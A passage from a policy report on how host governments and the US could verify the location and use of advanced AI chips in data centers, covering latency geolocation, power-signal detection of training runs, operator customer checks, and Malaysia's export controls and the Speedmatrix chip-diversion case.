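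Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to at most 100 km of distance. If a chip in Johor answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 km from the server. If someone had moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because the signal may have taken an indirect route. GPS would be no substitute because its signals are too weak to get through a data center's walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

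The results so far are coarse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the method as relatively imprecise. Using 167 landmarks, the experiment in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) placed one Nvidia V100 within 270 km of its declared site and a newer B200 within 44 km. Neither margin would reliably distinguish Johor from Singapore, just across the strait, and a 270 km radius around Ajman includes part of Iran.

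Combining the delays from several landmarks and checking the route the data took can improve the estimate, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a landmark very close to the chip helps even more. This gives the host an advantage, because it can put a server next to the data center, or inside it if the permit allows.

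A determined smuggler could get around the test in several ways. He could extract the chip's key and leave behind a cheap device that uses it to respond in the chip's place. If the verifier's estimates assume ordinary internet speeds, a fast private line could make a distant chip look closer than it is. He could also take over a landmark server. The method doesn't cover shipping and storage, because a chip in a crate can't respond.

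*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that the most feasible way to check locations is a central system of such pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It also warns that this approach has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Avellar and Grunewald cite modest cost estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks.

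Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in December 2025, lets customers follow the performance of their chips across several data centers. Nvidia has confirmed that the tool can also show which country the chips are in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the tool so that the US Commerce Department could audit where their chips were. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

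The requirement applies to non-US "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. G42 calls itself a neocloud, so the requirement could cover clusters that G42 runs for itself, but it wouldn't cover Microsoft's. Neither report mentions giving host governments access, so an Emirati official who wanted the readings would have to ask G42 for them.

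### What the operator knows about its customers

Cloud providers such as Microsoft need to know whom to bill. Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small providers and found that they typically hold a customer's name, address, payment details and tax number, along with the time, device and internet address of each log-in. Customers can fake much of this, but they can't easily fake the record of which machines they rented and for how many hours, because the operator creates it. An official could therefore learn accurately that a customer rented ten thousand chips for six weeks, but not who was behind the shell company that rented them.

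Banks handle this problem with enhanced due diligence, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the people behind a client. Heim and colleagues suggest the same for the few customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model. An operator can also compare a customer's stated use with its usual line of business. For example, a property agency renting two thousand chips to design medicines should raise questions. Avellar and Grunewald think this comparison is only weakly effective. They also think know-your-customer checks in general are better for screening buyers before a sale than for monitoring them afterwards, when a company that passed may soon change owners.

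The operator may also not want to check its customers closely. A G42 executive told CSIS that its compliance costs were too high and that it was losing customers to companies with looser controls. G42 reasonably used this to argue for common standards worldwide. Because operators face this pressure, a host that relies on their checks should occasionally test them, for example by picking twenty large accounts and tracing their owners independently.

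Even a careful operator knows only about its own customers. To stay below a reporting threshold, a developer can split a training run between several cloud companies. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) calls this tactic compute structuring. A host that received usage figures from every operator on its territory could add them up, but it would still miss any part of the run that took place abroad.

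Resale creates a similar gap. If an Emirati company rents chips from Azure and sells access to them under its own brand, Microsoft's records may show the Emirati company but not its customers. The official then has to ask the Emirati company the same questions.

### Telling training from serving

The simplest evidence about workloads is chip-hours. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the rental time gives the most computing a customer could have done. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate compute accounting. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days. At about 10^15 FLOP per second each, the chips could perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the customer can't have used them to train a model that requires 10^25 FLOP. A customer with ten times as many chips might have trained such a model, or it might have trained fifty small models or run a chatbot.

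Network traffic can help distinguish these possibilities. During a large training run, the chips exchange a lot of data in regular patterns but send little outside the site. A chatbot receives questions and returns answers all day. The operator can measure both internal and external traffic, but the telecom company that connects the site can measure only external traffic. External traffic can mislead an official, because a customer might use a finished model to process a stored archive of documents. This work needs hardly any internet traffic and could look like training from outside.

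Training and serving a model also differ in how they use power. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to share their results, about once a second, so the site's electricity use rises and falls at the same rate. Requests to a chatbot arrive at random times, so serving a model usually doesn't produce this regular pattern.

In 2026, three research teams tried to detect AI training from measurements taken at different distances from the chip. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia's own software reports, such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single H200 while it ran seventeen AI models and twenty-five other kinds of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in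 Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the electricity supply of a whole data center.

| Study | Measurement | Readings per second | Training without disguise | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own readings, nine chip models | 1 | 98.2% accuracy, 3% false alarms | 43% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cables of one chip | 10 million | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
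| Kimpson and colleagues | Site's power supply, simulated | 2 or more | At least 96% of five-minute periods detected, 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute periods detected, 87% of runs after a day |

The accuracy figures matter less to a host than who could tamper with the readings. The chip's own readings pass through software the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could replay earlier, harmless figures. Those readings are suitable if the host trusts Microsoft and both want to check a customer. If the host doesn't trust the operator, it needs its own instrument. The sensor in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment would work, but someone has to open the servers to fit it and probably watch over it afterwards. A meter on the site's main supply is much easier to install and seal.

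The host can't use its existing electricity meter for this, because billing meters normally record consumption over many minutes, which averages away the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues found that the meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

The rhythm also drifts. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so an overheated chip or a congested cable can slow the whole run for hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a perfectly steady rhythm but only 23% of runs whose rhythm drifted by 0.4 cycles a second. A method borrowed from submarine detection and gravitational-wave astronomy, which follows a faint signal as its frequency changes, detected every run with that much drift.

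An operator can disguise a training run by varying the amount of work in each step. This breaks up the run's rhythm without slowing the chips, but the model learns less from the same amount of work. In small tests, the disguise that worked best needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28% to 69%. The lost efficiency is a deterrent, but a state-backed developer with spare chips might accept it.

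Buying such meters for every site would be premature. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center, and they built their own model of how serving uses power. They assumed that one job used nine-tenths of the AI power, but a Microsoft site with many customers could run hundreds of smaller, overlapping jobs. They also assumed that the power supplies and any batteries between the chips and the meter would leave the rhythm intact. Some harmless work, such as processing documents in large batches, also has a similar rhythm.

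False alarms would also take up a lot of an office's time. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% error rate means about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues reduced this to about one a day per thousand sites by combining the evidence from many periods before raising an alarm. The chip-level method has the same problem. If an operator checked 10,000 jobs, including 20 training runs, a 3% false-alarm rate would flag about 300 innocent jobs. Heim and colleagues thought even a 5% error rate might be too high, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

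A more modest approach is to check what the operator has declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a method that includes recording the declared work separately on the same chip for comparison. If Microsoft said that a hall served one model, an inspector could look for departures from that model's normal pattern. This would suit a hall with a single stable use better than one that takes on new customers every hour.

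All of these methods depend on training and serving remaining distinct, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that they may not. Developers now do some training by having a model answer many questions and rewarding the good answers, and most of the computing in that process can look like ordinary serving. A finished model can also become more capable when given more computing time per answer. A host that monitored only classic training runs could miss both this kind of training and the added capability.

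### What encryption hides from the operator

How much Microsoft can see depends on which service the customer buys. If a customer sends questions to a model that Microsoft runs as a service, Microsoft knows which model it is and that the job is serving. If the customer rents bare machines and brings its own software, Microsoft knows how hard the machines are working but normally cannot see the code, the data or the model. Cloud companies design their systems this way because customers insist.

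Customers usually encrypt their data in storage and while it travels over a network. A telecom regulator that copied the traffic from Ajman would learn when data moved, how much moved and which addresses exchanged it, but not its contents. But data normally has to be unencrypted while a chip processes it, so an operator who controls the machine could in principle read it then.

Confidential computing closes much of this gap. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and uses keys that stay in the hardware to encrypt whatever leaves it. Before sending any data, the customer gets a signed statement from the machine identifying its hardware and software. If the statement matches what the customer expects, it releases the key to its data. The operator's administrators can still switch the machine off, but they shouldn't be able to read what is in the protected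 area.

Confidential computing limits what a government can achieve by pressuring the operator. A government could otherwise make Microsoft try to look at a customer's job, even if Microsoft might at first refuse. With confidential computing, Microsoft may truthfully answer that it can't, at least as long as the protection works and someone else holds the keys. This would apply equally to orders from Washington and Abu Dhabi.

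When customers use confidential computing, the operator still knows which account rented the machines, how many there were, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they used. Encryption also shouldn't hide the once-a-second pattern of a training run, because the chips still have to calculate and exchange results. A host that only wants to hear about very large runs therefore loses little information, but one that wants to know whether a customer is designing malware can no longer see most of what it would need.

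The same technology could eventually give the host better evidence. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could use a protected area to prove a specific fact, such as which safety test it had run on a model, without revealing the model. This use still needs development, and the host would need to trust the chip maker's keys and the program that produced the proof.

Physical sensors can also undermine the privacy that encryption provides. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used a chip's physical emissions to work out the structure and contents of an AI model, and other experiments that reconstructed users' text. Customers could reasonably object if a government with a history of surveillance asked to install high-speed sensors on individual chips. A slow meter on the whole site's supply should reveal far less, which gives a host another reason to prefer it.

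### Microsoft's UAE capacity, estimated in two ways

Without asking about anyone's work, an official can use either the number of chips or the electricity supply to estimate how quickly the Microsoft sites could perform 10^25 FLOP.

The figure of 10^25 comes from the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than that many FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and accept extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. These rules apply to developers who offer models in the EU, wherever they train them. The Act places no duty on the UAE, but its threshold is a convenient way to identify training runs that at least one regulator considers important.

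Microsoft's licence figures of 21,500 and 60,400 A100 equivalents add up to 81,900. The calculation assumes that all of the chips have arrived and are working, that each can perform 312 × 10^12 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, that the run achieves 40% of that speed, and that every chip works on the same job:

- 81,900 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 1.02 × 10^19 FLOP per second
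- 10^25 ÷ (1.02 × 10^19) ≈ 980,000 seconds, or about 11 days

The run would take 15 days at 30% of peak speed and nine days at 50%. The assumption that all the chips would work on a single job is more doubtful. The total covers four types of chip, probably in several buildings, and in an ordinary training run the faster chips would have to wait for the slower ones. The GB300s alone would need just over two weeks if they were all connected at one site.

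For the electricity estimate, the official can use Microsoft's 200 MW expansion. CSIS gives 50,000 to 60,000 H100s for a 100 MW site, so 200 MW would hold 100,000 to 120,000. This allows 1.7 to 2 kilowatts for each chip. The chip itself draws up to about 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest is for the other computer parts, the network and the cooling. If the site is full of H100s that each perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at peak, and one job again uses all of them at 40% of that speed:

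- 100,000 to 120,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4.0 to 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP per second
- 10^25 ÷ (4.0 to 4.8 × 10^19) ≈ 208,000 to 250,000 seconds, or about 58 to 69 hours

Newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity, so 200 MW of GB300s would finish sooner.

The computing speed estimated from electricity is four to five times that estimated from the licences because the licences were for chips that Microsoft had or could ship by late 2025, while the 200 MW comes later. A fairer comparison for the licences is with the three earlier sites, where CSIS expected 80,000 to 90,000 H100s in total. At the speeds used here, 81,900 A100s are equal to only about 26,000 H100s, or roughly 30% of that number.

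There are several innocent explanations. The halls may have been partly empty, Microsoft may have filled some of them with ordinary servers or obtained further licences, or it may have calculated its "equivalents" differently, since it didn't publish the conversion. The official can't tell from her desk which is right. But she can now ask Microsoft a precise question, and a current electricity reading would help her judge the answer.

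From either estimate, the official can conclude that the sites could support a 10^25-operation training run within days or weeks, but not whether one happened. The same number of operations could instead be used for serving, producing about 50 trillion tokens, or word fragments, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2024 that the company was turning away customers who wanted raw chips for training because demand for serving was so high. Microsoft's statement that the UAE sites are for serving is therefore plausible, but the official would need the operator's usage records or a reliable power signal to confirm it.

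She could also miss a run that counts under the Act, because the 10^25 threshold applies to a model's total training compute. A developer could do 60% of the training in Texas and 40% in Ajman, and the host would measure only the 40%.

### Staff and equipment for a national monitoring office

An office that wanted to do this work for itself would need an unusual mix of people:

- inspectors who can draw a random sample from an inventory and check a chip's cryptographic identity;
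- electrical engineers to install and seal fast power meters, with signal-processing specialists to interpret the readings;
- cloud engineers who know what an operator's billing and usage logs contain, and so what to ask for;
- financial investigators who can trace the owners of foreign companies.

The equipment is probably easier to obtain. The office would need the meters, a landmark server near each large site, and a few servers with each common type of chip to record what known training and serving jobs look like. It would also need the operator's help to get recordings from each site when nobody was training there, which Kimpson and colleagues recommend using to set the alarm threshold. All of this material would need strong protection, because a list of who rents which chips would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

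The American experience suggests that money alone won't solve the staffing problem quickly. The Trump administration asked for $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, for the 2027 financial year. Avellar and Grunewald think BIS would still be short of resources, and they would have exporters and accredited private auditors do much of the checking. But BIS has to track controlled goods around the world, while a host only has to cover a limited number of sites in its own territory. A host could hire private auditors too, but it should pay them itself, since an auditor who depends on the operator for work has a reason to overlook problems.

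None of the three governments appears to have announced an office with this full range of skills. The UAE has the easiest access to expertise. Khazna's central command centre is meant to collect building data from all its sites, G42 runs its own AI clusters, and Microsoft says that nearly 100 of its employees in the country are engineers. But these experts work for the landlords and operators the government would be checking, so it would need at least a small team whose careers didn't depend on those companies.

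Saudi Arabia has something closer to an inspectorate. Its National Cybersecurity Authority and its communications regulator could add chip counts and electricity readings to their existing assessments and registers. Analysing workloads would be new to them, because cybersecurity assessors normally look for weaknesses in a system rather than measure what its customers are computing.

The energy reports Malaysia gets from large consumers would help estimate capacity but not detect a pattern in power use that repeats every second. Its communications commission would need cloud engineers to make good use of its authority to demand documents. The operators in Johor are hiring the same people, so the commission would probably have to pay well above normal civil service salaries or share a team with another government.

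## Controlling chips at the border, with Malaysia as the case

A host state that can't analyse workloads can still try to control where the chips go. Malaysia has tried to do this through trade law, under US pressure and with little information about who was importing the chips.

### The American request and the task force

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would use their products. Companies in Singapore had sent servers from Dell and Supermicro on to Malaysia, and Singapore's law minister said the servers probably contained chips subject to US export controls, according to CNA's *Malaysia probes alleged Nvidia chips moved from Singapore*. His government was still trying to find out whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia.

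In March, Malaysia's trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, told the *Financial Times* that the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received. Fortune reported that Washington wanted to be sure the servers reached their intended destination and did not "suddenly move to another ship". Zafrul had formed a task force with the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, to tighten the rules on data centers. Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Gobind was co-chairing a data center task force with Zafrul's successor, Johari Abdul Ghani. By then its work also covered the industry's demand for energy and water.

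To monitor every shipment, a government has to record chips entering the country and control those leaving it. So far Malaysia has made a chip-specific rule only for those leaving.

### How the export permit works

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 requires permits for goods on the Strategic Items List, such as military equipment and nuclear materials. Section 12 is a "catch-all" for unlisted goods that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. On 14 July 2025, the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) applied section 12 to AI chips through its *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025).

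Suppose a company in Johor wants to send ten servers, each containing eight H100s, to a buyer in Jakarta. It first has to check whether the chips are powerful enough for the directive to cover them. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and the directive covers chips that score 4,800 or more. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores 4,992, just above the threshold, while an H100 scores about 16,000. The directive also covers some weaker chips that pack a lot of computing into a small area. It applies to computers that contain covered chips, so the company's servers are covered too.

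Under the directive, the company must also notify the authorities if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will use the chips for a "restricted activity". This means supporting the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or dealing with people who support them. The duty applies to anyone who intends to export the chips, move them between ships or aircraft in Malaysia, or bring them through in transit. The directive is also addressed to freight forwarders and other intermediaries.

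The notice must reach MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before the shipment. The company uses the form in MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* to report the chip model, quantity and country of origin, the end user and end use, the route, and whether the end user is a military body. The secretariat assesses the form and emails the company to say whether it needs a permit.

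If the authorities are willing to allow the shipment, the company applies for the permit. It must attach the manufacturer's export classification and a re-export licence from the country the chips came from. Malaysia's approval of a shipment of American chips can therefore depend on earlier US approval. The form's checklist requires the US licence only "if applicable", so a shipment that doesn't need one could presumably still get a permit.

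A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit (about $5 million), and an individual who does so faces up to ten years in prison. The maximum penalties are halved for those who act without knowledge. Although the duty depends on knowledge or suspicion, the lower penalties could cover an exporter who overlooked obvious warning signs. The guideline's examples of such signs include buyers that are shell companies and an unusually large number of chips for a data center with no clear purpose. Under the guideline, the rule also applies in free zones.

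### Which exports need a permit

MITI described the rule much more simply in a statement on the day it issued the directive. The ministry said that all exports, transhipments and transits of US-origin high-performance AI chips would need a permit, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips*. The statement differs from the directive in two ways.

The directive requires notice only when there is a known or suspected link to weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) concludes that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no such knowledge or grounds for suspicion doesn't have to notify anyone. The law firm Baker McKenzie found it unclear how closely MITI would examine exports to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work, which are the exports the United States most wants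 to prevent.

The directive also covers more chips than the statement, since it doesn't mention American origin. Baker McKenzie notes that the directive's main chip category mirrors the one in US export rules, but a chip designed anywhere would count if it met the thresholds.

The guideline removes most of the practical difference. It tells companies to submit the form for any chip that meets the thresholds or that they are unsure about, whether or not they suspect anything. The secretariat then decides whether they need a permit.

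Malaysia notified the measure to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in July 2026. The WTO (2026) describes it as "non-automatic licensing" for exports of advanced AI chips, meaning the government can refuse a licence. The entry cites the security exceptions in world trade law and a United Nations resolution on weapons of mass destruction. It doesn't limit the measure to American chips, so an exporter should submit the form for every chip above the thresholds, wherever it was made, and expect to need a permit if the chip is American.

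An exporter who ignored the guideline could still be hard to prosecute. The offence is a breach of section 12, and the defence could argue that nobody had reason to suspect a link to weapons. Malaysia could avoid this argument by adding the chips to the Strategic Items List, because goods on that list need a permit whatever the exporter suspects. MITI said in July 2025 that it was considering this, but the chips were still "unlisted" in the WTO notification a year later.

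### The Chinese engineers and their hard drives

The permit rule covers chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. It doesn't cover who uses them while they are there.

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data for building AI models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in SpaceDaily's *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips* (2025). They planned to use Nvidia servers in Malaysian data centers and take the finished models back to China. In June, the Malaysian government said it was verifying reports that a Chinese company might be getting around US export controls in this way. Press accounts of MITI's statements in July 2025 and November 2026 don't include the result of that check. The permit rule followed a month after the government's June statement.

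Even if the government had confirmed every detail, the new rule would not have applied, because it covers only hardware. The data arrived on hard drives, the chips stayed in their racks, and the engineers took home only model files, for which they wouldn't have needed a permit. A customer in China could also rent the same servers over the internet without making the trip.

Johari acknowledged the gap in November 2026, when reporters asked about another company accused of channelling Nvidia chips to Chinese users. He said that if the company had bought the chips for its own use in the data centers, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

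### The Speedmatrix investigation

The company was Speedmatrix, the Malaysian arm of the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed. Megaspeed reportedly bought $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*. Speedmatrix rents space in Malaysian data centers and brings in its own servers. Megaspeed denies any illicit trade in chips.

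Malaysian ministers gave several accounts of the case in November 2026:

- On 10 November, Johari said that his ministry had not started an investigation because it had no evidence that Speedmatrix had broken Malaysian law.
- On 12 November he said that some tenants of Malaysian data centers had imported chips and then re-exported them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*.
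- On 13 November, MITI said that it was checking with customs whether Speedmatrix's chips had left the country.
- A day later, the home minister disclosed that police had been investigating the alleged diversion of chips through Malaysia since April 2025. He didn't say whether Speedmatrix was a suspect.
- On 18 November, Johari said he had yet to see documents showing that any tenant had traded the chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*.

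Some of these statements are compatible, because the police were looking at the whole trade rather than one company. But they suggest the ministry leading the investigation didn't have a settled view of what had happened. The home minister declined to say whether the police had found evidence of diversion. None of these reports mentions a prosecution under the 2025 directive.

Inspections had also failed to settle whether Megaspeed illegally transferred chips. In December 2025 the company said that MITI, Nvidia and BIS, the US export control agency, had carried out on-site inspections and reviews and found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. MITI later replied that any visits it had made were routine monitoring and that it had never cleared the company. To tell whether chips are missing, an inspector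 needs to know how many should be there, and Malaysia had no reliable way to find out.

Malaysia doesn't require a permit or licence to import AI chips, MITI confirmed in CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. On 1 December 2026, about 20 months after the United States reportedly asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment, Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He wanted the United States to provide a list of the importers.

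Some of that information must already exist in Malaysia or abroad. *The New York Times* used trade records to count more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025, according to *The Business Times*. Malaysian customs should have import declarations for them, though these may describe the goods only as servers. The government's main problem may be that nobody has put the records together.

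All of those shipments arrived before the directive took effect on 14 July 2025. If the chips had also left Malaysia by then, a prosecutor would have to rely on older law, such as the general wording of section 12. A false customs declaration might be easier to prove, since that offence doesn't require any link to weapons. It is a serious offence under the Customs Act 1967, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

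### The planned disclosure law

Malaysia now plans to collect the missing information by law. Johari said in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose the number of AI chips they import, their electricity use, their location, and their operators and hyperscale customers. The Digital Ministry expects to present a Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill to Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*.

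The electricity figures would help find large discrepancies. By the estimate used earlier for Microsoft's sites, 10,000 H100s need about 17 to 20 MW. If a tenant had imported that many and its halls were drawing only 5 MW, most of the chips would be idle or somewhere else, and an inspector would have good reason to visit. But 200 missing chips would reduce the draw by only about 0.4 MW, which ordinary changes in use could easily hide. Tom's Hardware points out that chips may also sit in storage for a long time before anyone installs them.

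Johari also wants data centers to pay for all the electricity capacity they reserve, even if they use only half of it. He proposed this to stop companies from booking power years before they need it. Tom's Hardware notes that the charge would also raise the cost of keeping an empty hall as cover for smuggling.

The disclosure duty would apply only to chips under US export controls, so Malaysia would still not know the total AI computing capacity on its territory. Johari also didn't say whether operators would have to report serial numbers, which an inspector would need in order to check that the chips in the racks are the ones that arrived.

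Information about customers will be harder to get. As of late November, MITI had no details from operators about their customers in China. In a report from The Star that The Straits Times republished, Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, called this understandable because operators had never had to provide such details and most operators were bound by confidentiality agreements. Landlords that rent space to companies such as Speedmatrix may not know who uses the computing. Tan suggested a confidential reporting system that would let the authorities find the affected sites without exposing commercial secrets.

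### The trade agreement with the United States

Malaysia has also signed a promise to follow American export controls, but it is doubtful whether the promise binds it. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025), signed on 26 October 2025, would require Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" through its own regulatory process (Article 5.2). Malaysia would also have to ensure that its companies didn't undermine the controls, and cooperate in restricting dealings with companies on the US Entity List, an export blacklist. In return, the United States could take Malaysia's cooperation into account when applying its own controls.

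Malaysia's government described this as a much smaller commitment. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) says that the countries would only cooperate on sensitive technology and that Malaysian law would still govern how they did so. That is right about the procedure, but it leaves out the promise to align with every American control.

The agreement takes effect 60 days after both countries confirm that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs the deal was based on. Johari then called the agreement "null and void", according to Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026), but later Malaysian reports left its status less clear. By July he was promising to consult members of Parliament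 before the government decided whether to ratify it, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). In November 2026, MITI said that Malaysia didn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. That policy would be hard to reconcile with Article 5.2 if the agreement were in force.

The agreement could also limit what Malaysia may demand, if Malaysia ratified it. Article 2.1 forbids import licensing that restricts American goods, so a permit that let officials turn away Nvidia chips could cause a dispute. A simple duty to register imports would probably be acceptable. Article 3.4 would stop Malaysia from requiring American companies to provide source code as a condition of doing business, but a regulator could still demand it for a specific investigation.

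### Malaysia's reasons for and against doing more

The data center industry accounted for 35% of the investment Malaysia's government approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion). In 2021 it accounted for less than 1%, or 1.25 billion ringgit, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

Malaysia's data center industry depends on American chips, which gives the government a reason to tighten its controls. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and three of its neighbours. Bankers told The Straits Times that about half the financing deals for new Malaysian data centers had stalled while lenders waited for clarity from Washington. CIMB Bank estimated that the restrictions could reduce Malaysia's 2027 economic growth by 0.19 percentage points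 in the worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, argued that more oversight could help the country attract investors who want a secure location.

But industry estimates suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 GW of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, so strict customer checks could drive away a lot of business that is legal under Malaysian law. China was also Malaysia's largest trading partner in 2025, with 17.7% of its total trade. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* reports that one member of parliament asked during a debate whether the trade agreement would oblige Malaysia to sanction China whenever the United States did.

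The government has tried to stay neutral by leaving the choice to companies. Johari said that anyone who wanted American chips had to follow American rules, and that those willing to comply could buy them. Malaysia can then say that it isn't enforcing foreign law, while companies comply mainly because the United States threatens to withhold chips. Staying neutral became harder after the United States blacklisted Speedmatrix and several related companies. Malaysia pledged to tell data centers not to host or provide services to them, which comes close to enforcing the American blacklist.

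Malaysia can also fairly complain that the United States asked it to track chips without telling it who was buying them. Singapore similarly said it had received limited information or help from American authorities when it investigated Megaspeed. The American worry is reasonable too, since a company can bring thousands of chips into Malaysia without a permit and the trade minister says he doesn't know who the importers are.

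A register of imported chips, with serial numbers, would help with both complaints. The secretariat could check export applications against it, and inspectors could use it to choose which chips to look for. Malaysia could start one without waiting for an American list or deciding whether Chinese customers may use the chips.

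## What the United States monitors through export controls

Malaysia has asked the United States for a list of its chip importers, but the United States may not have a complete one. American officials learn about chip shipments mainly from licence applications, and until November 2026 most buyers in Malaysia didn't need a licence. Buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia have needed one since late 2023, so the United States has known much more about chips shipped there. But in July 2026 it stopped requiring licences for the main AI companies in the UAE.

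### How US control follows a chip abroad

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, continue to apply to a controlled chip after it leaves the United States. They also apply to chips that were never there. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips in Taiwan, but the EAR cover them because they are products of American technology. Three kinds of movement can require a licence:

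- an export, such as shipping servers from California to Abu Dhabi;
- a re-export, such as sending the same servers on from Abu Dhabi to Riyadh;
- an in-country transfer, which is a change of end user or end use within one country. If Microsoft sold some of its servers in Ajman to an Emirati bank, that would be a transfer even if the servers stayed in the same rack.

A licence application lists the chips, the quantity, the buyer, the end user and the intended use. BIS reviews the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and can attach conditions to the licence. For a data center, these might limit who may enter the halls and which customers may rent the chips, and require regular reports. A company that breaks these conditions violates the EAR and risks fines, prosecution and losing access to future chips. Microsoft has to collect information about customers in Ajman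 to keep its licence, so the United States can learn about them without sending anyone there.

The host state may never see these conditions, since US law generally keeps licence information confidential. An official in Abu Dhabi should ask Microsoft what it has promised to report to the US government, because the company may already be compiling much of the information she wants.

### End-use checks and the host's consent

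BIS can also inspect buyers and goods in person. A pre-licence check establishes whether a proposed buyer exists and does the business it claims to do, and a post-shipment verification confirms whether the goods arrived and are still there. Many of these checks are carried out by export control officers, whom BIS posts to some American embassies and consulates. One officer works in the UAE with the Emirati authorities, according to the July 2026 rule published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

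At a data center, the officer would compare serial numbers in the racks with the shipping records and ask the staff who uses the machines. Replicas could fool the officer as easily as they could fool a host-state inspector.

The officer needs both the company's permission and the government's consent to make a visit in the UAE. A licence condition can secure the company's permission in advance, but it can't bind the host government. China's commerce ministry takes part in American checks on Chinese territory under a 2004 understanding between the two countries. A host government could reasonably ask to take part in the same way and to receive a copy of the results.

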